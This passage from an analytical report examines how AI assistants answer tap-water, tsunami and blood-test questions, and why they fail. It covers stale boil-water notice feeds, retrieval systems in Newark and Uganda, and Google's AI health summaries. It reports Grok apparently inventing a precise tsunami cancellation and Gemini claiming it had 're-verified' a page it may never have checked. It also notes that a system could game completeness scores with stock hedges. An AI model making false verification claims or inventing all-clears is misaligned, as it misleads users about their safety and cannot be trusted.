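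The times don't support this explanation, though. McCreery's timeline lists cancellations for Guam, American Samoa and Hawaii at 39, 19 and 58 minutes past the hour. Most time zones differ by whole hours, so conversion usually leaves the minutes unchanged, and none of these times becomes 3.23. The earliest cancellation also didn't come until 10.39pm Hawaii time. Grok could still have picked up another country's cancellation.

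Or Grok may have made the whole thing up. Many tsunami stories end with officials cancelling the warning because no large waves arrived, so a language model could easily produce that ending. This is probably the best guess, and it would explain why Grok gave such a precise time for something that never happened.

Gemini's error suggests that it wasn't reading the current page on the official site, tsunami.gov. It may never have opened the site, or it may have received an old copy of the page. The transcript doesn't show which, because a language model can write "I have just re-verified" whether or not it checked anything.

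Some of these faults have turned up in other settings. According to PPC Land (2026), a Google AI Overview in July 2026 included a claim that an Ontario bakery was about to close, confusing it with an Illinois bakery of the same name. Links don't always help users catch such errors. The Miami Herald reports that the AI company Oumi analyzed correct AI Overviews and found that the linked pages did not fully support 37 percent of them in October 2025 and 56 percent in February 2026.

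### One city, several right answers

No one has reported an assistant giving a wrong answer in any of the water cases below. These cases are useful because the right answer varied by street and by day.

On April 24, 2026, after an incident at a water main, the city of Mountain View, California, told people in one neighbourhood not to use their water at all. A notice the next day allowed them to flush toilets but not to wash their hands. By May 1 the city had changed this to a boil-water notice for about 67 homes. City of Mountain View's *Notices* (2026) records that on May 6 the city lifted the notice for 46 of them but kept it for the other 21, on Drucilla Drive and Carla Court.

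That day, people in 21 Mountain View homes needed to boil their water, but those in the other 46 and everyone else in the city did not, so no single yes or no answer was correct for the whole city.

An assistant can still give false reassurance if it follows the earlier rule of saying "safe" only when the chance of danger is below an illustrative 1 in 501. If 21 homes are under a notice, a randomly chosen home meets that condition in any city with more than about 10,500 homes, and Mountain View is well above that size. The assistant could therefore ignore the notice and tell all 21 households that their water is safe, even though the city's website lists their streets. Asking the user for a street name takes a few seconds and prevents all 21 errors.

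Atlanta issued a much larger notice that spring. On Friday, May 22, a power failure at a treatment plant lowered the water pressure downtown. The City of Atlanta's *Boil Water Advisory* (2026) estimated that the affected area had about 50,000 customers and offered a map where residents could look up their address. The city lifted the notice at 7:30 the next morning, after tests had found no contamination.

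In October, a problem at another plant led to a boil-water notice. Williams (2026), in *Boil-water advisory issued for Southwest Atlanta and 3 other cities*, reported that Atlanta's water department had issued it for part of Atlanta and for South Fulton, Fairburn and Union City. An assistant that checked only Fairburn's website could have missed it. Even with a user's exact address, the assistant might have needed to ask whether they had lost their supply or noticed low pressure, because the advice to boil water was for people who had.

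An assistant that searched in October for Atlanta's boil-water notice might also have found the one from May, which says at the end that people can use the water without boiling it. For someone in southwest Atlanta, that advice would have been five months out of date.

Small places can have the same problem within days. Ford River, a township in Michigan, published *Boil Water Advisory Lifted* (2026) on June 18 and exactly the same text again on June 26. Presumably there was a second boil-water notice in between. While that notice was in force, a search could have turned up the first all-clear, which refers only to "the affected areas" and doesn't name them. The two pages differ only in the date above the text, so if an assistant copies the text without the date, readers can't tell which notice was lifted.

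Official templates don't prevent this. EPA's *Drinking Water Advisory Lifted* (2017) offers utilities ready-made social media posts. The sample tweets have blanks for a web link and, in most cases, the place, but none for the date or time.

### How a notice starts and ends

The 24-hour deadline for urgent warnings starts when the utility learns of the problem, which can be long after contamination began, according to the federal rule on the legal website FindLaw. Within the same 24 hours, the utility must also start consulting its regulator, usually a state agency, which can order repeat notices. If the problem is cloudy water, which can be a sign of poor filtration, the regulator may first have to decide whether the case is urgent. If that consultation doesn't happen in time, a related rule, also on FindLaw, gives the utility up to 48 hours in total.

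The utility must choose a method that should reach everyone it serves. It has to use at least one of broadcast media such as radio or television, notices in conspicuous places, hand delivery, or another method that the regulator has approved in writing. A small utility can therefore comply by putting a paper notice through every door, without publishing anything online. Its customers would know about the notice, but an assistant searching the web would not find it.

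Federal rules require utilities to tell the public about certain violations and emergencies, but EPA explained in its report to Congress that they don't specifically require boil-water notices. EPA recommends including advice to boil water where germs are the concern. States decide when a boil-water notice is necessary, so the federal deadline may not cover a precautionary notice after a pipe breaks.

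Some utilities may also miss the deadline. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Must Improve Oversight of Notice to the Public on Drinking Water* (2019) found that some regulators did not track which notices utilities needed to issue or had issued.

A notice usually ends after tests come back clean and the regulator agrees. The County of San Luis Obispo's *Boil Water Notices Lifted for All Affected Communities* (2025) announced that the state had allowed several California communities to lift their notices at about noon on a Saturday. The county put this online within minutes. An all-clear can also come in stages. Savannah, Georgia, lifted a notice for the last remaining areas on a Sunday, two days after issuing it (City of Savannah, 2025). The 24-hour rule sets no matching deadline for telling people that a notice is over.

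The county's 2025 page, with its headline saying notices had been lifted for all communities, could now mislead someone. Friedman (2026) reported in *San Luis Obispo neighborhoods issued do not drink notice* that on November 23, 2026, the city of San Luis Obispo told two neighbourhoods not to drink their tap water after an alarm indicated a possible break-in at a storage tank. An assistant that searched for notices in San Luis Obispo that morning might have found the county's old page.

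### No national feed

There is no single national list of current notices that software could check automatically. Thirteen states publish their notices in an accessible form, and the Environmental Policy Innovation Center singles out West Virginia for letting programs request the data directly. Only 9 of the 13 include the water system's official identification number. Without it, software has to match systems by name, which the centre found difficult.

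EPA had similar trouble when it tried to count the notices from 2021. It found about 4,000 but could not determine whether 899 of them had ended. It also found that 302 notices lacked details such as the water system's name, in some cases because a press release named only the town. Some states delete a notice from their website once it is over, to avoid confusing people. If a notice disappears, an assistant can't tell whether the state has lifted it or the page has failed to load properly.

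EPA's national database on water systems mainly records violations. Utilities report to their states every month and the states pass on part of the data, so state records may be more recent, according to EPA's *Primacy Agency Drinking Water Data*. A staff member at the Environmental Policy Innovation Center looked up the system that had served their university in North Carolina and found no significant violations in ten years. During that time, a main broke and lost nearly 1.5 million gallons, which led to an order not to drink the water, and a larger break followed a year later. An assistant that relied on this database could correctly report no significant violations while students were under orders not to drink the water.

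The U.S. Code's *Annual study on boil water advisories* requires EPA to study boil-water notices every year. But the 2021 study appeared in May 2024, so these studies can't help anyone decide whether to boil water today.

By contrast, one office issues every tsunami alert for Hawaii. Each alert has a number, a time and an indication of when to expect the next bulletin, but Grok and Gemini still got the answer wrong.

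### What a daily update costs

Suppose a good feed did exist and an assistant copied it every 24 hours. A 72-hour notice could start at any point between updates, and the assistant would keep answering "safe" until the next update, which could be moments or nearly a day later. On average, the assistant would be wrong for 12 hours, a sixth of the time the notice is in force.

The same delay occurs when a notice ends, with the assistant still telling people to boil water for an average of 12 hours after the utility has lifted it. This only wastes some fuel and inconveniences them.

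Shorter notices are harder to catch. Atlanta's notice in May lasted about 22 hours, counting from the city's update at 9.30am. An assistant that updated once a day would have had a 2 in 24 chance of missing it entirely and so being wrong for all 22 hours. Otherwise it would have been wrong for 11 hours on average. Weighting the two cases by their chances gives

(2 ÷ 24) × 22 + (22 ÷ 24) × 11 ≈ 11.9 hours

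which is over half of the notice. The calculation for other lengths is the same:

| Length of notice | Chance of missing it entirely | Average time wrongly "safe" | Share of the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 75% | 5.3 hours | 88% |
| 22 hours | 8% | 11.9 hours | 54% |
| 72 hours | 0% | 12 hours | 17% |

With hourly updates, the average delay for all three would be half an hour.

Even 17 percent is probably too optimistic as an estimate of how many people get a wrong answer during a long notice. People are more likely to ask at the beginning, when the water turns brown or a neighbour mentions a warning. If half of all questions came in the first 12 hours of a 72-hour notice and the rest were spread evenly over the remaining 60, about 40 percent of the answers would be wrong. (The pattern of questions is invented, and a utility could replace it with its own call records.)

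The delays also add up. If a utility takes its full 24 hours to issue a notice and the assistant has just missed it, almost 48 hours can pass between the utility learning of the danger and the assistant mentioning it.

### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to put a time on every answer. If an assistant says "Atlanta's website listed no boil-water notice for your address at 9.15am", the user can check the claim and see how old it is. However, Grok's false answer also included a precise time, which probably made it more convincing. The time should therefore come from the software that fetched the page, and the language model should not be able to change it. The answer should also state separately when the assistant checked the page and when the utility last updated it, because a page checked a minute ago may still contain last week's information.

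Developers can also set an expiry limit, after which the assistant stops using information it can't reconfirm. The tsunami bulletins show that this limit is hard to choose. Each included a promise of further messages "hourly or sooner", which suggests a limit of 60 minutes. But of the 13 gaps between the first 14 bulletins for Hawaii, ten were longer than an hour, and the longest was 89 minutes. With a 60-minute limit, an assistant would have had no valid bulletin for 130 of the 825 minutes, or about 16 percent.

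A limit of 90 minutes would have covered every gap, but it would also have let the assistant use old information for longer. If the assistant had lost its connection just after the 2.17pm bulletin, it would have kept reporting only a watch until 3.47pm, more than an hour after the centre issued the warning. With the shorter limit, it would have stopped at 3.17pm.

When a warning reaches its time limit, an assistant must not treat it as "no warning". An answer of "no notice found" should expire quickly, while a notice in force should stand until an official source lifts it, because false reassurance does more harm than an outdated warning. The drawback is that some notices would never end, because some states don't publish when a utility lifts them. People who keep seeing a notice they know is over may not believe the next one.

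A direct connection to the official feed would remove much of the guesswork, and the dedicated alert Google added after the earthquake presumably used one. Most states offer no such feed for water notices. Official sources also make mistakes. On the night of the tsunami, Kauai County, Hawaii, had to correct a statement after ten minutes to make clear that people no longer needed to evacuate (Kauai Emergency Management Agency, *11:15 P.M., July 29, County of Kaua‘i, Tsunami Warning downgraded*, 2025). An assistant that had copied the first version would have needed to detect the correction.

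Beaty (2025), in *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here’s how to fix that*, recommends that authorities announce the all-clear as deliberately as the warning and sign it digitally. Software could then reject any cancellation without a valid signature, including one made up by a chatbot. But an old all-clear would still have a valid signature, so each one would also have to identify the notice it ends. If a small utility never signed its all-clears, an assistant that required signatures would treat the utility's notices as in force indefinitely.

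When the feed fails, the assistant should not say whether a warning is in force now. It can still pass on the last alert it confirmed, with the time, and send the user to the official source. For a tsunami, the last alert is essential. If an assistant had lost its connection at 6.45pm, shortly before the waves arrived, it should have repeated the 6.39pm warning and told people to act on it, because saying only "I can't confirm that" could have kept someone on the beach.

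Under strict abstention, an assistant could seldom give a direct answer about tap water notices outside the 13 states with accessible lists, unless the utility published them reliably. Many users would find this annoying, and a developer might be tempted to let the assistant guess. The utility's phone number would be more useful than a guess, at least while someone is there to answer it.

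## Assistants that answer from documents: Newark and rural Uganda

Many developers try to stop a language model from guessing by giving it documents to answer from. In this method, called retrieval-augmented generation, software finds passages in a collection of documents and the model writes its answer from them. The collection's owner chooses what goes in and can replace a page when a rule changes, without retraining the model.

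The software usually splits the documents into short passages and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers calculated so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It converts the user's question the same way, picks the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's, and gives them to the model along with the question. Teams in Newark, New Jersey, and in Uganda have built water assistants this way and asked people to rate the answers.

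### How the Newark system works

*Relevance is not enough* (Nakarmi, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that researchers at the New Jersey Institute of Technology built with the Newark Water Coalition, a community group. They surveyed residents and interviewed community leaders before designing it. One of their example questions is "What is causing lead in drinking water?"

The system first compares the question with the headings in its documents, because a short question resembles a heading more than a paragraph. It measures the match by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they have nothing in common. With invented vectors of only two numbers, (3, 4) for the question and (4, 3) for a heading, the similarity is

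(3 × 4 + 4 × 3) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96

where each 5 is the length of a vector. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers. If no heading scores above 0.51, the system searches the full text instead.

A small language model, gpt-4o-mini, then grades each passage from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a direct answer). The system passes on those graded 2 or 3 and keeps the others in reserve.

Next, another small model, Mistral-7B, checks the passages for missing evidence. It sorts the question into one of four types (causal, regulatory, comparative or explanatory), each with its own checklist. For the question about lead, the passages should, among other things, name the source, explain how lead gets from there into the water, and mention other possible causes. The checklist for regulatory questions includes what the rule means for an ordinary person's safety. If something is missing, the system looks through the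 reserve passages, then writes new queries and searches once more. Sorting the question by type is another form of intent classification, but a wrong category does less damage here than in the Cape Town chatbot because it changes only which evidence the system looks for.

GPT-5.2 then lists claims with the evidence for each and states what remains unknown. Finally, it rewrites the claims for residents in one of two styles, "caring neighbor" or "city hall translator". On a readability scale where higher scores mean easier text, "caring neighbor" answers scored 51 to 52, "city hall translator" answers scored 41 to 42, and answers with no style scored 36. The style did not significantly affect how complete people found the answers.

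The published answers to the lead question show that the extra steps can remove useful information. A simpler version of the system, without the filter or the checklists, listed lead pipes, brass fixtures and lead solder, and said that acidic or low-mineral water corrodes plumbing more. The full system's answers left out the solder and the acidity, but added that how much each source contributes varies from home to home. The solder is also worth knowing about, especially for someone who has just confirmed that they have no lead pipes.

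### Relevant answers that leave things out

Developers often test such systems with automatic relevance scores, which measure whether the passages and the answer stay on the topic of the question. Nakarmi and colleagues also wanted to know whether an answer was complete. They worked with community members to define a complete answer as one that includes everything the person needs to understand what the information means for them and makes clear what is uncertain.

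Two annotators rated 648 answers for completeness on a five-point scale. The relevance scores explained 1.4 percent of the variation in their ratings. Using the scores to predict a rating would reduce the typical error by less than 1 percent compared with guessing the average every time. Most of the rated answers came from closely related versions of one system, so the figure might be higher across a more varied set of assistants, but it would have to be much higher for relevance to substitute for completeness.

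Evaluations of other water assistants have relied on such scores. *WaterCopilot* (Vickneswaran, Dickens and colleagues, 2026), which describes an assistant for managing the Limpopo River Basin in southern Africa, reports an overall score of 0.80 from a standard set of automatic measures, including answer relevance. *Application of large language models in developing conversational agents* (Ravindran, Sermet and colleagues, 2025) reports an accuracy above 89 percent for a group of water-quality chatbots. An answer can score well on both kinds of measure and still omit a fact that would have changed what the user did.

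Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators*, found many such omissions. They searched for 13 diagnoses that doctors dispute, using Google's AI Overviews and the AI search engine Perplexity. When they entered only the name of the condition, every answer mentioned the dispute. When they asked for its symptoms, only 56 percent of Google's answers and 69 percent of Perplexity's did. The other answers listed symptoms, perhaps quite faithfully, of a condition that may not exist. (A language model labelled the answers, and the researchers spot-checked its work.)

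The equivalent question about water might be "How long should I boil water to get rid of lead?" An assistant could accurately quote one minute from a passage about boil-water notices, but boiling does not remove lead, so the user would still drink it.

### Why silence about uncertainty counts as a gap

Nakarmi and colleagues chose not to score openness about uncertainty separately, because an answer could then be rated fully complete while hiding its limits. People need to know those limits to judge how far to trust the answer and what to do next. An answer that omits them leaves readers more confident than the evidence justifies, which was the failure that worried the community members most.

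The argument is convincing for safety questions, but under a combined score, a rating of 3 could mean either that the answer lacked a fact or that it sounded too sure, and a developer would need to fix these in different ways. A system could also raise its score by ending every answer with "this can vary from home to home", which is true throughout Newark but doesn't help residents decide about their own homes.

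### A gain that rests on four answers

The main result in the system's favour is that completeness rose from 0.60 without the filter to about 0.75 with it.

| Version | Text given to the model (characters) | Answer relevance | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 56,032 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| Filter only | 2,243 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Filter and one general check for gaps | 2,216 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Filter and checklist by question type | 2,226 | 0.69 | 0.75 |

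The test used 160 questions from a larger set that the team had expanded by asking GPT-5.2 to play a worried resident. The comparison of the three filtered versions covers 84 questions, and the figure for the version without a filter comes from just four answers.

Four ratings are weak evidence. The score of 0.600 almost certainly means that those answers averaged 3 out of 5, since the other obvious way of converting the ratings can't produce that number. Three more points in total across the four answers would have raised the score to 0.75 and eliminated the gain. The statistical test also provides little evidence of a difference, with a p-value of 0.38. If the versions were equally good, chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 38 percent of the time.

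The paper notes the small sample and gives the baseline score only "for reference", yet its abstract and limitations section both credit the system with improving completeness. It may well do so, but four answers are too few to show that, or to show that the filter is harmless. The 25-fold cut in text does make the system cheaper to run.

There is better evidence on the checklists, and it is disappointing. They flagged missing evidence in 61 of the 84 questions, and the second search filled every gap in 45 of those. Success depended heavily on the type of question:

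| Type of question | Questions | Gaps at first | Gaps after the second search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory | 13 | 22 | 3 |
| Explanatory | 30 | 26 | 5 |
| Causal | 35 | 37 | 16 |
| Comparative | 6 | 2 | 2 |

But annotators did not find the answers more complete once the gaps were filled. The completeness score was 0.749 with the checklists and 0.751 with the filter alone. Nakarmi and colleagues suggest that most of their questions were too direct to need the extra evidence. The checklists may also call for the wrong evidence. The one for causal questions requires a comparison with an unaffected source or period, which a scientist would want but a parent asking about drinking water probably wouldn't. The 45 successes are also uncertain because Mistral-7B, a small model, apparently judged whether its own searches had filled the gaps.

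None of the versions answered without documents, so we can't tell from the study whether retrieval helped. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) compared answers with and without retrieval. Eighteen medical experts checked the passages and answers for 200 medical questions. Only 22 percent of the retrieved passages contained anything a good answer needed, and for 31 percent of the questions none did. With retrieval, the share of GPT-4o's answers rated factual fell from 68 to 62 percent. Both models tested also tended to drop correct points they had made without documents if the passages didn't mention them, which might be what happened to the solder in Newark.

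For a question about whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and the smaller of the two models included her in its answer. Better searching and filtering helped most models, but GPT-5.4 still did slightly worse on average with documents than without. Those tests mostly covered established medical knowledge, which a strong model has already learned. Kim and colleagues expect retrieval to matter more for new or local information, and most questions about a particular tap depend on such information.

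### Automated judges

Rating hundreds of answers by hand is slow, so researchers increasingly have a language model do it. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) counted 7 studies of these model judges in 2024, 81 in 2025 and 46 in the first two months of 2026.

In the Newark study, an automated judge with written instructions had a correlation of only 0.41 with the human ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. The team then trained the judge, a small model called Qwen 2.5-7B, on 60 percent of the rated answers and tested it on the rest. The correlation rose to 0.73, which, when squared, suggests that the trained judge could account for roughly half of the variation in the ratings. People's views of completeness were therefore fairly predictable, so random noise in the ratings can't be why relevance explained so little.

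The 0.73 may overstate the judge's performance. Many questions had several closely related answers, and if some were used for training and others for testing, the judge was tested on answers very similar to ones whose ratings it had been trained on. On a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, the judge scored 0.54 against the human ratings, while the two annotators scored 0.65 against each other. Nakarmi and colleagues recommend using such judges to screen systems early on and leaving the final check to people.

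An automated judge can also be consistent without being right. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel. Completeness may be especially hard to judge, since the judge has to notice what an answer leaves out. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) notes that earlier research had not settled whether an automated judge could match skilled clinicians at assessing completeness.

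A judge trained on two people's ratings learns their standards. Other people's standards may differ, as an evaluation in Uganda found.

### WASHtsApp and the expert who disagreed

WASHtsApp is a WhatsApp chatbot that answers questions about water, sanitation and hygiene. Kloker, Luyima and Bazanya (2024) describe in *WASHtsApp* how they built it at Ndejje University for rural communities in Uganda. They used basic retrieval, with a single source document and no checklists.

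To test the chatbot, they collected 93 questions, mostly from lists of job interview questions for water and sanitation officers. They assumed that villagers would ask the chatbot what they might ask an officer. Four experts, two from Ndejje and one each from Germany and the United States, rated every answer and judged 86 percent "perfect" or "sufficient" and 3 percent "wrong".

These are percentages of ratings. Four experts each rated 93 answers, which makes 372 ratings. Only 11 of these were "wrong", and ten came from the same expert. The other experts had rated the same answers "perfect" or "sufficient". One expert considered about 11 percent of the answers wrong, while the other three together gave that rating once in 279 ratings. If each "wrong" had been equally likely to come from any of the four, the chance of a split this uneven would be about 1 in 30,000, so this expert must have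 known something the others didn't or applied a different standard.

Kloker and colleagues suggest that short questions without context can be read in several ways. An answer about where to dig a well might suit one region and not another. This is plausible, but the disagreement still matters because a villager's message would be just as short. One expert may also have caught real errors that three others missed. Counting ratings can't distinguish between these explanations. For a safety check, the ten disputed answers are the most valuable result, and the next step would be to ask the expert what was wrong with each one.

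The trial with users instead measured whether people accepted the chatbot. They tried WASHtsApp for a few minutes, often on the researchers' phones, and 71 gave usable answers to a questionnaire. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated it 4.36 for ease of use, 4.11 for usefulness and 4.34 for intention to use it. The trial didn't test whether participants would notice a wrong answer. If they wouldn't, their high intention to use the chatbot makes its errors more dangerous. Four participants asked for a way to download WhatsApp status posts, so some people weren't clear about whose service they were using. A conference presentation by Kloker, Luyima and Bazanya (2026) in July still reported the same 86 percent and 71 users.

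### Errors in the source

WASHtsApp's only source was *Water Supply, Sanitation and Hygiene (WASH)* (2021), a guide for village health workers from the Solomon Islands Ministry of Health and Medical Services. The experts considered it highly relevant to rural Uganda, and much of it is, such as the advice to build toilets at least 50 metres from a well. But its page on treating drinking water has several problems that a chatbot could pass on.

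The guide recommends boiling water for 5 to 10 minutes, whereas CDC considers one minute enough at most altitudes. The longer time is more cautious but uses extra fuel. The advice on filters isn't cautious enough. The guide says a filter of sand, gravel and charcoal removes parasites, bacteria, viruses and chemicals, but a simple filter of this kind can't be relied on to remove viruses or every chemical. CDC tells people under a boil-water notice to boil filtered water as well. The guide also recommends leaving clear bottles in the sun for six hours, without mentioning that this takes longer in cloudy weather, and it doesn't list chlorine.

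If a mother asks whether her water is safe now that she has built a sand filter, a chatbot that follows the guide would reassure her, perhaps falsely. The answer would score well on the usual automatic measures because it is relevant and faithful to an official document. An expert could catch the error, but only if one of the test questions covered it.

A collection with several independent sources would help, because the system could at least detect when they disagree. It would then need a rule for choosing which one to follow. For safety advice, it could give the more cautious version and mention the disagreement.

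Official records about a single house are harder to cross-check. Newark planned to replace about 18,000 lead service lines, starting in 2019, after tests found some of the highest lead levels of any major US city. Federal prosecutors alleged that two people at one contractor deliberately left lead pipes in the ground and hid this with misleading photographs and forms (DOJ, *Construction Company CEO and Foreperson Charged with Conspiracy to Commit Wire Fraud*, 2024). Both have pleaded not guilty, and the case's future was uncertain in January 2026 (Pillets, *After Alina Habba's ouster, Newark's lead pipe fraud case is in limbo*, 2026).

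If the allegations are true, an assistant could find the right record for the right address, quote it correctly, and still tell a family that their lead pipe is gone while they are drinking from it. Prosecutors refer to dozens of pipes. Even 36 among 18,000 would be 1 in 500, just above the illustrative limit at which an assistant should stop saying "safe". Investigators dug more than 400 holes to find out what was there, which no search of documents could have shown. An assistant can, however, say that "the city's records list this pipe as replaced" and add that a test of the tap would confirm it.

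### What the collection doesn't contain

Often there is no record for an assistant to draw on. Thousands of US water systems still don't know where their lead pipes are, according to WPLG's *The push to remove lead pipes is on* (2026), an Associated Press report. In Trenton, New Jersey, where the same contractor worked, the state has ordered the city to dig at 19 suspect addresses but has not released the addresses, so an assistant can't warn the people who live there.

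General documents can explain what lead does, what the limits are and how to get a test, but they can't supply the result of a test that nobody has done. A model may give an answer anyway. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, 2024) found that large models of the time did very well when the retrieved text contained the answer, but often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it didn't. The Newark system's explicit list of unknowns is a sensible response to this problem.

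Documents also go out of date, and a collection built last month can't include this morning's boil-water notice. WaterCopilot addresses this by also querying live databases for rainfall, reservoir levels and river flow alerts. A tap water assistant could do the same with boil-water notices where a feed of them exists.

If a Newark resident asks whether the water is safe for a baby, the most useful unknown for the assistant to state would be that its documents include no lead test from that resident's tap. It could then give the utility's phone number and advise using bottled or properly filtered water for formula until a test result arrives.

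## Google's AI summaries on normal blood test values

An assistant can draw on correct documents and still mislead people because it has no information about the person asking. In January 2026 the Guardian, a British newspaper, reported this problem in Google's AI Overviews. People who searched for the normal range of liver blood tests got many numbers but "no accounting for nationality, sex, ethnicity or age of patients", according to the Guardian, as quoted in Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026). Medicines and existing illnesses matter too, according to Business Standard's *Google removes some AI health summaries after wrong advice sparks alarm*. Doctors warned that seriously ill people could wrongly think their results were normal and put off treatment.

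Search Engine Journal's *The Guardian: Google AI Overviews Gave Misleading Health Advice* recounts that the newspaper tried a range of health searches and showed the summaries to charities and medical experts. One summary advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat food. The charity Pancreatic Cancer UK called this "completely incorrect" and said it could leave patients too weak for treatment. Another summary listed the pap test, which screens for cervical cancer, as a test for vaginal cancer. A specialist can spot these errors just by reading the summary, but the misleading liver test ranges are harder to catch because every number in them may be correct for some people.

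### How a correct range misleads

A laboratory usually sets a normal range by testing a group of healthy people and taking the middle 95 percent of their results. A different group would give a different range. Suppose that the upper limit for a liver enzyme is 34 units per litre for women and 45 for men, and that a summary gives a single limit of 40 for everyone. (The numbers are invented.)

| Result | For a woman | For a man | According to the summary |
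|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | High | Normal | Normal |
| 43 | High | Normal | High |

The summary falsely reassures the woman whose result is 38 and falsely alarms the man whose result is 43. Anyone whose result lies between their own limit and the published one gets the wrong answer. Lowering the published limit to 34 would protect the women but falsely alarm every man with a result between 34 and 45.

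Age can matter even more, because growing bones release alkaline phosphatase, one of the substances in a standard liver panel, so a healthy teenager's level can be above the adult range. Nationality matters partly because laboratories in different countries use different units. American laboratories usually report bilirubin, another part of the panel, in milligrams per decilitre. British ones use micromoles per litre, which makes the number about 17 times larger for the same blood. A British patient who compares a normal result of 15 with an American limit of 1.2 will be alarmed needlessly.

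Comparing a result with the normal range doesn't show for certain whether someone is well, even when the range is right for that person. Ranges are set so that about 1 healthy person in 20 falls outside them on any one test, and someone with serious liver disease can still have results within them. Every reader needs to know this, and a summary that gives only numbers leaves it out.

### The same error with manganese in water

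One missing fact about the user can change the answer, as with manganese, a metal that occurs naturally in groundwater. EPA's 2004 health advisory gives a level of 1 milligram per litre for exposures of up to ten days and 0.3 for a lifetime. But for infants under six months, EPA advises using 0.3 even for ten days, because young babies may absorb more manganese and get rid of less.

Suppose a town's water contains 0.6 milligrams per litre for a week. That is well below the ten-day level for a healthy adult but twice the level for a formula-fed baby. An assistant could tell a parent that EPA's short-term level is 1 milligram per litre, so the water is fine. The official figure and the comparison would both be correct, but the answer would be wrong for the baby. The utility's record wouldn't help either, because exceeding these advisory levels breaks no federal rule.

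### What Google removed

On Sunday, January 11, the Guardian reported that Google no longer showed AI summaries for "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" or for the same question about liver function tests. On the Tuesday, Gizmodo found that Google showed short excerpts from ordinary search results for these searches instead. Reporters who typed "LFT reference range" or "LFT test reference range" (LFT stands for liver function test) still got a summary at first. Within hours these searches had also stopped producing summaries, according to the news site Storyboard18, although Google still offered to answer them in AI Mode, its chatbot-style search.

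Google appears to have blocked summaries for particular phrases, adding more as journalists named them. Nobody outside the company can be sure, because Google doesn't comment on individual removals. The Guardian had also found that the same search could give different summaries at different times, so one missing summary is weak evidence of a block.

Google had described a different approach in 2024, after a summary suggested using glue to keep cheese on pizza. It wrote in *AI Overviews: About last week* that it doesn't "simply 'fix' queries one by one" but makes updates that help with broad sets of searches, including new ones. It also mentioned extra limits on when health summaries appear. Google has not described in detail any broader changes that followed the liver reports.

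Summaries about cancer and mental health stayed up. Google told the Guardian that they linked to well-known and reputable sources.

Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust, a charity now called Liver UK, welcomed the removal as "excellent news". But she complained that shutting off a single search was "not tackling the bigger issue of AI Overviews for health", Dataconomy reports. The Patient Information Forum, a British membership body for people who produce health information, had already given Google a report on health charities' concerns in July 2025, according to its *PIF to call for UK-wide framework for safe AI-generated health information*.

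### Google's defence

Google says the vast majority of its health summaries are accurate. Its clinicians reviewed the examples and found that many were "not inaccurate" and had support from high-quality websites, which is quite plausible for the liver ranges. Google also objected that many of the Guardian's examples were "incomplete screenshots", and the missing context could in principle have appeared further down. It had some reason to be wary because people had circulated faked screenshots in 2024, including some about smoking while pregnant.

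Featured snippets, the older excerpts that appear above search results, may not be much better than AI summaries. Google says the two are about equally accurate. An excerpt from a hospital's page can list the same range without mentioning age or sex, so removing the summary doesn't supply those facts. Readers can at least see that the excerpt comes from a single page, and they may open that page for the rest.

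This defence doesn't address the main complaint. A clinician who checks a summary line by line will approve a range that is right for men, and so will software that compares the summary with the linked page. To find the error, the reviewer has to ask what a particular patient, such as a woman with a result of 38, would do after reading the summary.

An average over all health searches is also a poor guide to searches about liver test ranges. People who look up these ranges often have a test result already, perhaps because a doctor suspected a problem. If only 1 in 100 of them needed further care, the chance of danger would still be about five times the illustrative limit of 1 in 501 for telling someone that all is well.

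Google reported in a 2024 post that it had found policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced an AI summary. That figure excludes any violations Google missed. A summary that gave a correct normal range for a blood test without context probably wouldn't have counted as a violation.

### Why blocking phrases fails

People can ask for the same range in many ways. Take three terms ("normal range", "reference range" and "normal values"), six names for the tests ("liver blood tests", "liver function tests", "LFT", "liver enzymes", "ALT" and "AST"), and the choice of starting with "what is the" or not. That makes

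3 × 6 × 2 = 36

searches, and blocking two leaves 34. The two may be among the most common, so the block could cover more than its share of users. But the list of 36 doesn't yet include spelling mistakes, other languages, or people who type their own result and ask whether it's bad.

Blocking specific phrases also makes the problem look solved, because journalists naturally retest the searches they reported, and those are the ones that will pass. A useful retest needs wordings that the company hasn't seen.

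A regional court in Munich considered a similar problem in a case unrelated to health. Google's summaries had falsely linked two publishers to scams, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). The summaries no longer appeared, but the court found that the risk of repetition remained, partly because nothing prevented the algorithms from producing the same claims again. It also rejected Google's argument that users could check the linked sources. Google said in June that the decision was not yet final.

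### What a fix by subject would need

The system would have to recognise the subject of a search however the user words it. For blood tests, the subject might be any question about whether a laboratory result is normal. This is intent classification again, and developers can measure it in the same way. The system would let misleading ranges through if its recall were low, and would also block harmless questions, such as what a liver function test is, if its precision were low. People who haven't seen the examples used to build the system should write the test questions.

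Clinicians would then have to decide which facts the answer depends on for each kind of test. The assistant could ask users for these facts, but many people won't want to type their ethnicity and list of medicines into a search box. Most blood tests have an easier solution, because laboratories usually print their own range beside the result. A summary could tell people to use that range and explain that a normal result does not rule out liver disease, perhaps without giving any numbers. For manganese, the assistant could ask whether a baby under six months will drink the water, or give both levels.

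The fix would also have to cover every place where people can ask. Removing the summary but offering AI Mode just below it helps only if AI Mode handles the subject properly. Because a new model can bring back an old error, someone has to test the answers again after each update.

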